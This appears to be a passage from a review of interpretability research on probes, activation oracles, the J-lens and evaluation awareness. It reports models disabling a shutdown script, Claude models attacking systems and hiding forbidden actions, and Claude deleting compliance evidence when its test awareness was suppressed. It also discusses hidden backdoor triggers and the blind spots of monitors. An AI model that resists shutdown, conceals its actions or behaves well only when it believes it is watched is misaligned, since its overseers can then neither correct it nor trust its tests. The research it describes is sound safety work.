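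Outside researchers have had mixed results with the original J-lens. *JLence* reproduces the method on four open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, and reports that answers appeared earlier than with the logit lens. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens was better at every layer of GPT-2 small, and that using five times as many training texts made little difference. GPT-2 small may be too small to have much of this kind of reasoning. Anthropic studied only large models and doesn't know how the effect depends on size.

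*A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, accepts the main claims and expects the J-lens to be useful, though limited, for tasks such as suggesting hypotheses about strange behaviour.

### What single words can't express

The J-lens can name only concepts that have a single token in the model's vocabulary. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in a text the model reads, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to notice that they belong together. An idea without an obvious name may be spread over many tokens or not appear at all. The tokenizer therefore helps to decide what the lens can show, which has nothing to do with how the model reasons. (*Verbalizable Representations* includes early methods for phrases, but its researchers think these need improvement.)

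A list of words also lacks grammar, so it omits the relations between words that negation, conditions and degrees of certainty depend on. The list "user", "assistant" and "lie" doesn't show who is lying to whom, or whether the model has just ruled out a lie. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" are easy to connect only because the reader already knows the question.

Much of what a model does doesn't appear in the list. The J-lens directions account for at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations, with about 25 words active at a typical position. In one experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, so it must have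 used information about the language that the swap didn't affect.

In another test, Claude broke lines of text at the right length even though the lens showed no numbers. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. So when the lens shows nothing, the model may still have the information and be using it.

### Training a second model to read activations

An activation oracle is a copy of a language model with additional training. It takes another model's activations and a question about them as input, and can answer in whole sentences. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles for four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Haiku 3.5.

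1. Run the original model on a text and record activations at 25%, 50% or 75% of its depth.
2. Give the oracle a question with placeholder tokens, and add the activations to its own residual stream at those positions.
3. Train the oracle to produce the correct answer, adjusting only a small set of added weights.
4. Repeat for about a million examples.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) lists three kinds of training example: conversational questions about an activation, yes-or-no classification tasks, and text in which the oracle predicts the words before or after the recorded activations. Researchers can then ask questions that weren't in the training data, and can use the oracle on a fine-tuned version of the model without retraining the oracle.

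An oracle's answer can depend on how the question is asked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model trained to have a known hidden property believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The study asks twice, with the two options in opposite orders, because the oracle may favour the option it read last. Suppose the score for "evaluation" minus the score for "deployment" is +1.5 in one order and −0.5 in the other. The average is +0.5, but the order moves the score by 1.0 in either direction, so asking only once could have given either answer.

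A more serious danger is that the oracle, a language model trained to give good answers, will invent a plausible one even if the activation doesn't contain the information. *Building Better Activation Oracles* names invented answers, vagueness and the lack of a way to verify faithfulness as problems with existing oracles.

Even a correct answer can mislead, because activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding text, and an oracle may reconstruct the prompt and answer from that. An oracle asked which animal the model represented in the question about legs could recover "spins webs" and infer "spider" itself. Its answer would be right even if the model had never represented a spider.

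Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the activation could help distinguish these cases. An oracle that reads the intermediate concept should then output "ant", while one that relies on the prompt should still output "spider". This test would work only for concepts that researchers have already located by other means.

The proposed improvements include better conversational data, text written by the model under study, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger signal from those activations. The researchers expect these changes to solve the problems only partly.

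Oracles can also consistently miss particular concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots in oracles trained on activations from models fine-tuned for Taboo, a game in which a player hints at a secret word without saying it. The oracles may have learned to ignore the secret word because it left a trace in many of the training activations but was rarely part of the correct answer.

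A related method, the natural-language autoencoder, trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. A description that leaves out too much will give a poor reconstruction, which provides a check that oracles lack. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that every sentence in the description is true.

### Faithfulness, coverage and cost

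| Source of words | Faithfulness | Coverage | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of thought | Can omit a decisive influence | Only what the model writes | None beyond the model's normal output |
| J-lens and its successors | Swaps can test whether the model uses a word | Mostly single words, and little automatic processing | One matrix per layer, calculated once |
| Activation oracle | No reliable check on a single answer | Any question, in full sentences | Extra training, plus a run of a large model for each question |

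Training the oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took 10 hours on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Training it for Llama 3.3 70B took 90 hours on the newer H200. Both runs used little compute compared with training the language models themselves.

The J-lens needs no training, but reading every activation with it takes a lot of computation. In Gemma 3 27B, listing the top words for one activation takes about 1.4 billion multiplications, nearly all of them to score the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Doing this after all 62 layers would take roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model. Checking for one chosen word takes only 5,376 multiplications per layer, so a monitor that looks for a short list of words adds very little computation, but somebody has to choose the words in advance, as with a linear probe.

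Researchers can also use one method to check another. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) applies a Jacobian read-out to every token of a chain of thought and tracks how concepts appear, move through the layers and reach the text. A classifier then uses these traces to detect unfaithful reasoning. Training the classifier requires examples already labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and labelling is easy for a planted hint but much harder for an influence nobody has thought of.

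## Why did two leading laboratories move away from complete reverse-engineering?

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic moved away from complete reverse-engineering because progress was slow, while cruder methods were already helping with safety problems in current models. Neither team claims that a full account of a language model is impossible, but their plans no longer depend on getting one. The drawback is that partial tools can't rule out problems that nobody thought to look for.

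### Google DeepMind: choose a task that can fail

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team, had hinted at the change in a September 2025 podcast. His interviewer, Wiblin, wrote that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as seeing no realistic way to understand models well enough for the "robust guarantees" that some people want.

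Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda and seven colleagues published on December 1, 2025, gives the team's reasons. Some of the obstacles are familiar, such as superposition, backup components that obscure the results of ablation, and persistent SAE errors. A newer obstacle is that a model working as an agent samples its tokens at random, calls software tools and reacts to the results over many turns, so a circuit for one prompt covers very little of what it does.

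The team thinks networks have some readable structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also help performance. Nearly all of the field's successes came from the readable part. The team is willing to ignore the tail or try to limit the harm it could do.

Its new approach starts from a goal that would help make artificial general intelligence safe. Researchers usually can't test that goal directly because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task, an objective test on a current model that should track progress towards the goal.

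| Goal | Proxy task | How the task could mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find hidden goals in future models | Train a hidden goal into a model and ask researchers who don't know it to find it | If they can search the training data, the suspicious documents may stand out |
| Detect deception | Catch a model lying in a natural setting, for example about tests it faked | A detector may catch only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" |
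| Stop models behaving differently when tested | Suppress this behaviour in a current model | The intervention may cause bad behaviour by itself |

Google DeepMind counts interpretability work as successful if it correctly predicts what the model will do or gets better results than simpler methods. A lower reconstruction error doesn't count, because nobody knows what it implies about an SAE's usefulness. The lab also prefers evidence that doesn't depend on interpretability jargon, such as "steering with this vector increases blackmail" rather than "this item seems to represent awareness of being tested".

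The team also recommends trying the easiest methods first. In one of its studies, a model solving maths problems on a computer learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the chain of thought of Gemini 2.5 Pro, without needing to examine its activations, and concluded that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown mattered more. When they wrote in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

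This is a good argument against using elaborate tools out of habit, but it may not apply to other models. Palisade, a research organisation, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown despite the clearer instruction. The method also needs a chain of thought that reveals the reason for the behaviour, and chains of thought are becoming less dependable for this.

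### Anthropic: find what the model leaves unwritten

Anthropic's team announced a similar change a year later. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the old agenda as fully understanding a network's mechanisms by splitting it into interpretable components and describing how they interact. The team now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two main applications are detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and how the effects of training generalise.

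Nanda and colleagues had stressed their disappointment with past research, while Lindsey puts more weight on the demand for explanations. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and people wanted to know why. Explaining such behaviour often depends on knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Claude Mythos 5.2 is also much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Reading a model's written reasoning, the simple method Google DeepMind favours, may therefore be getting less effective just as Anthropic needs it, which makes the practical case for studying internals stronger than it was in 2025.

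Google DeepMind's researchers try to limit free exploration to about two weeks, then look for a proxy task and drop the project if they can't find one. According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey's team of five instead preferred to explore until it understood something, and used objective tasks mainly as a final check. Google DeepMind thinks this worked partly because the team had early access to new models and private training data, which few outside researchers have.

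Anthropic does use benchmarks for some of its methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to descriptions of the model's activations did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without its training data, where they might otherwise have searched for suspicious documents. The test still used a planted flaw.

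### How a linear probe works

Both teams' simple methods include linear probes. To build one that detects harmful requests, a researcher follows four steps.

1. Collect harmful and harmless requests and label them $y = 1$ and $y = 0$.
2. Run the language model on each request and record one activation $x$, for example the residual stream at the last token after a middle layer.
3. Choose weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the following number is close to 1 for harmful requests and close to 0 for the others:

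$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

4. Test the probe on requests from other sources, preferably written in a different style.

In step 3, software usually minimises the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the harmful examples and $-\log(1-p(x))$ over the harmless ones, plus a small penalty on large weights. Each example changes $w$ in proportion to $(y-p)\,x$. If all the weights start at zero, $p$ is 0.5 for every request, so with equal numbers of both kinds, the first update points from the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Later updates correct for the examples this direction misclassifies.

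For Gemma 3 27B, such a probe has 5,377 adjustable numbers, and an SAE with a million items for the same activations has about 10.8 billion. The probe can still be better because it is trained with labels that show which differences matter, while an SAE has to describe everything in the activation.

Suppose harmful intent adds only 1 unit along its own direction. The SAE's sparsity penalty lowers an item's activation by $\lambda/2$, which is 2 units when $\lambda = 4$, so the item for harmful intent never activates. If the topic of the request varies with a standard deviation of 10 units and half the requests are harmful, ignoring intent loses only about 0.25% of the variance. A probe, however, can give this faint signal a large weight.

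A probe can also add up many weak clues. In a hypothetical case with 100 independent clues that follow bell curves, each clue alone might identify a harmful request correctly 56% of the time. The best weighted sum of all 100 would then be right about 93% of the time, and the best sum of 20 about 75%. This shows how a classifier with only a few SAE items could lose to a probe on the full activation, as happened in Google DeepMind's test on harmful prompts.

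Google DeepMind cites an exception, a study in which classifiers built from SAE items were better at finding personal information in text, although they did worse on English-only data.

A probe's simplicity also makes its result easier to interpret. A large second network could compute from the activation whether a request is harmful, even if the language model hadn't. A weighted sum is much less able to do this. Even so, the language model may not use the information that the probe finds.

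### Did Claude behave well because it recognised the test?

A study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, uses both teams' approaches. The model showed low rates of deception in safety tests, but Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, couldn't rule out that this was partly due to the model's awareness of being tested.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers tried to separate good behaviour from awareness of being tested. They first trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a middle layer and compared the average activation of its features between an early version of the model and the final one. Several features that had become more active on the alignment tests related to fake or fictional content. One of them responded to machine-generated text and made the model more likely to produce the placeholder word "lorem".

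The researchers chose ten SAE items that might be related to recognising a test. They made four more directions from pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario." and "The following is a real scenario." They subtracted the activation at the end of the second prompt from the activation at the end of the first:

$$v = h(\text{fictional}) - h(\text{real})$$

This is the first step in training a probe, with only one example of each kind. They then reran the tests while subtracting a multiple $c$ of one direction $v$ from the residual stream $h$ at every token, $h' = h - c\,v$. They adjusted $c$ by hand so that the effect was large but the text remained coherent.

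| Test | Mentioned being tested | Misaligned, normal run | Misaligned, awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, normal run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| 50 opportunities to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Opportunities for financial crime | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

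In one of the 100 scenarios, Claude played an assistant at a company that was secretly sharing its techniques with students. Before a compliance check, a maintenance window gave Claude the chance to delete the evidence without leaving a record. Claude normally refused, without mentioning a test. When researchers suppressed the direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", Claude did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that awareness of a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model doesn't write about it.

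As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten randomly chosen SAE items at the same strength as the selected ones. This reduced talk of testing by less and produced no misaligned actions, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the effect. It is harder to exclude the possibility that a direction contains something about ethics as well as testing, or that suppressing it makes Claude reason less carefully. Anthropic considers the first unlikely, since neither the prompt pairs nor the top examples for the items mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out.

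The 8–9% is also the highest result from 14 directions, and most of the others gave 1–5% or nothing. With only 100 scenarios, 8–9% is too close to Claude Sonnet 4's 11% to show which model is better. The comparison is also not quite fair, because nobody suppressed the older model's awareness of being tested. The research sabotage results are clearer evidence that Sonnet 4.5 had improved. Even with its awareness suppressed, it misbehaved in at most a few of the 50 cases, while Sonnet 4 did so in more than 40% of them.

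To see whether these items matter without interference, researchers took ten responses by the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 to each of the 100 scenarios. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the strength of the items predicted misaligned behaviour only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concludes that awareness of testing explains part of the improvement over earlier models, but that much of the improvement is probably real.

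Google DeepMind's account is slightly oversimplified. Nanda and colleagues write that Claude deliberately chose the most ethical action in order to pass, and that the best method was a direction made from one pair of prompts. Anthropic's researchers found no evidence of strategic deception, and suggest that recognising a test may simply remind Claude of its principles. In a second experiment, with longer conversations, two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour. One came from a pair of prompts, and the other was the SAE item for "fake or suspicious content". For suppression, the very simple method therefore seems to have worked about as well as the SAE, but an SAE had also helped to identify the problem.

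The problem persists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't write this down. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on its behaviour have been modest so far.

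### What only a complete account could show

Partial tools are good at confirming suspicions, but assuring people that a model is safe requires evidence that there is nothing else to find. Suppose a model inserts a security flaw whenever a prompt contains a trigger that occurs once in a million prompts. A test of 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including the trigger, and raising that chance to 95% would take about three million prompts. A probe won't help unless somebody suspects this behaviour and has examples of it. An SAE might reveal the trigger without that suspicion, but only if its dictionary has an item for it. A complete account of the model would include the trigger even if no test had included it. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes this older ambition as reverse-engineering a model "so we can say for sure there's no deception there".

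Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a more modest target in his essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). He wanted interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. In the longer term, he hoped for something like a brain scan that could reveal tendencies such as lying or seeking power before a model's release. He also warned that extremely capable AI might arrive before such a scan was ready.

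Lindsey's new priorities are compatible with the 2027 target, since a probe that catches a problem counts as detection. It will be hard to tell whether Anthropic has met the target, though. Researchers who plant 20 flaws in a model and find 18 know their success rate for planted flaws, but they can't tell whether they have found most of the others, because nobody knows how many there are.

Even a nearly complete account of a model gives little assurance unless researchers can also show that the missing part can't do much harm. An account that covered 99% of the neurons in Gemma 3 27B would leave out more than 13,000 of them. In Arora and colleagues' study of Llama, changing one neuron was often enough to switch the model's answer from a capital to its state. This makes complete understanding a poor basis for near-term safety plans, but not a bad research goal.

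Some researchers still pursue complete reverse-engineering. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) split the weights of small networks into components that have to add up to the original weights, which is meant to avoid the unexplained remainder that SAEs leave. VPD, the method Linsefors cites, also works on weights. Its developer, Goodfire, is much more optimistic than Google DeepMind about readable components.

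*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* accepts that undirected basic science may produce the most important discoveries, and its writers disagree about how much of it to do. They want complete reverse-engineering to continue as one bet among several, but they argue that the next researcher choosing what to work on will probably do more good with a measurable safety problem. That depends on how many people already work on each approach, which they admit is hard to judge.

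A commenter on the post objected that nobody could have asked Newton or Darwin to predict the practical benefits of their theories, let alone benefits within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both may be right about the history of science, but neither point shows which approach will make AI safer in the next few years.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* complains more specifically that work on internals takes extra effort and is then compared with methods that don't look inside the model. Only work that wins this comparison survives, and it isn't necessarily the work that produces understanding. Google DeepMind does welcome new methods once the standard ones have failed on a task. But reading the chain of thought worked well in 2025, and if the field had dropped every method that lost to it, researchers would be badly prepared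 for models that write down less of their reasoning.

### Was the aim misguided from the start?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025) that the whole approach was a mistake. In their view, large models are complex systems whose behaviour people can't expect to reduce to a few simple mechanisms. An explanation short enough for a person to understand would have to leave out almost everything in a model that takes up perhaps a terabyte. They recommended starting with patterns across many neurons that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and going into more detail only where necessary.

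A commenter on Google DeepMind's post, evidently Hendrycks, called the change of course "entirely foreseeable". He said he had left interpretability out of an earlier list of open problems in machine-learning safety because of these doubts, and blamed a culture of "genius worship" for the approach's long dominance. Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that responses to the work of the field's supporters ranged from scepticism to dismissal, even though the number of successes was rising fast.

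The argument about length is weaker than it looks, because no single person has to understand the whole explanation. Engineers can't keep a computer chip's billions of transistors in mind, but they can find the cause of a fault by looking up the relevant part. AI agents could search a very long description of a language model in the same way. However, engineers designed the chip in separate blocks with known functions, and training does not guarantee that a language model has such blocks. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection therefore holds if the messy rules of thumb in Google DeepMind's account produce much of a model's behaviour, and nobody has measured how much they produce.

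The Sonnet 4.5 study supports both sides. Its most effective directions were broad patterns of the kind that Hendrycks and Hiscott favour, and researchers could use them without identifying a circuit. But one of those directions came from a dictionary that earlier researchers had hoped would lead to a complete account of a model.

Hendrycks was right about where the two teams would end up, but that doesn't mean the teams could have known without trying. Google DeepMind's researchers had good reason to expect SAE probes to work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, and found out they were wrong only when they ran the test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says their mistake was spending the first half of 2024 on improving reconstruction scores before asking what the dictionaries were useful for.
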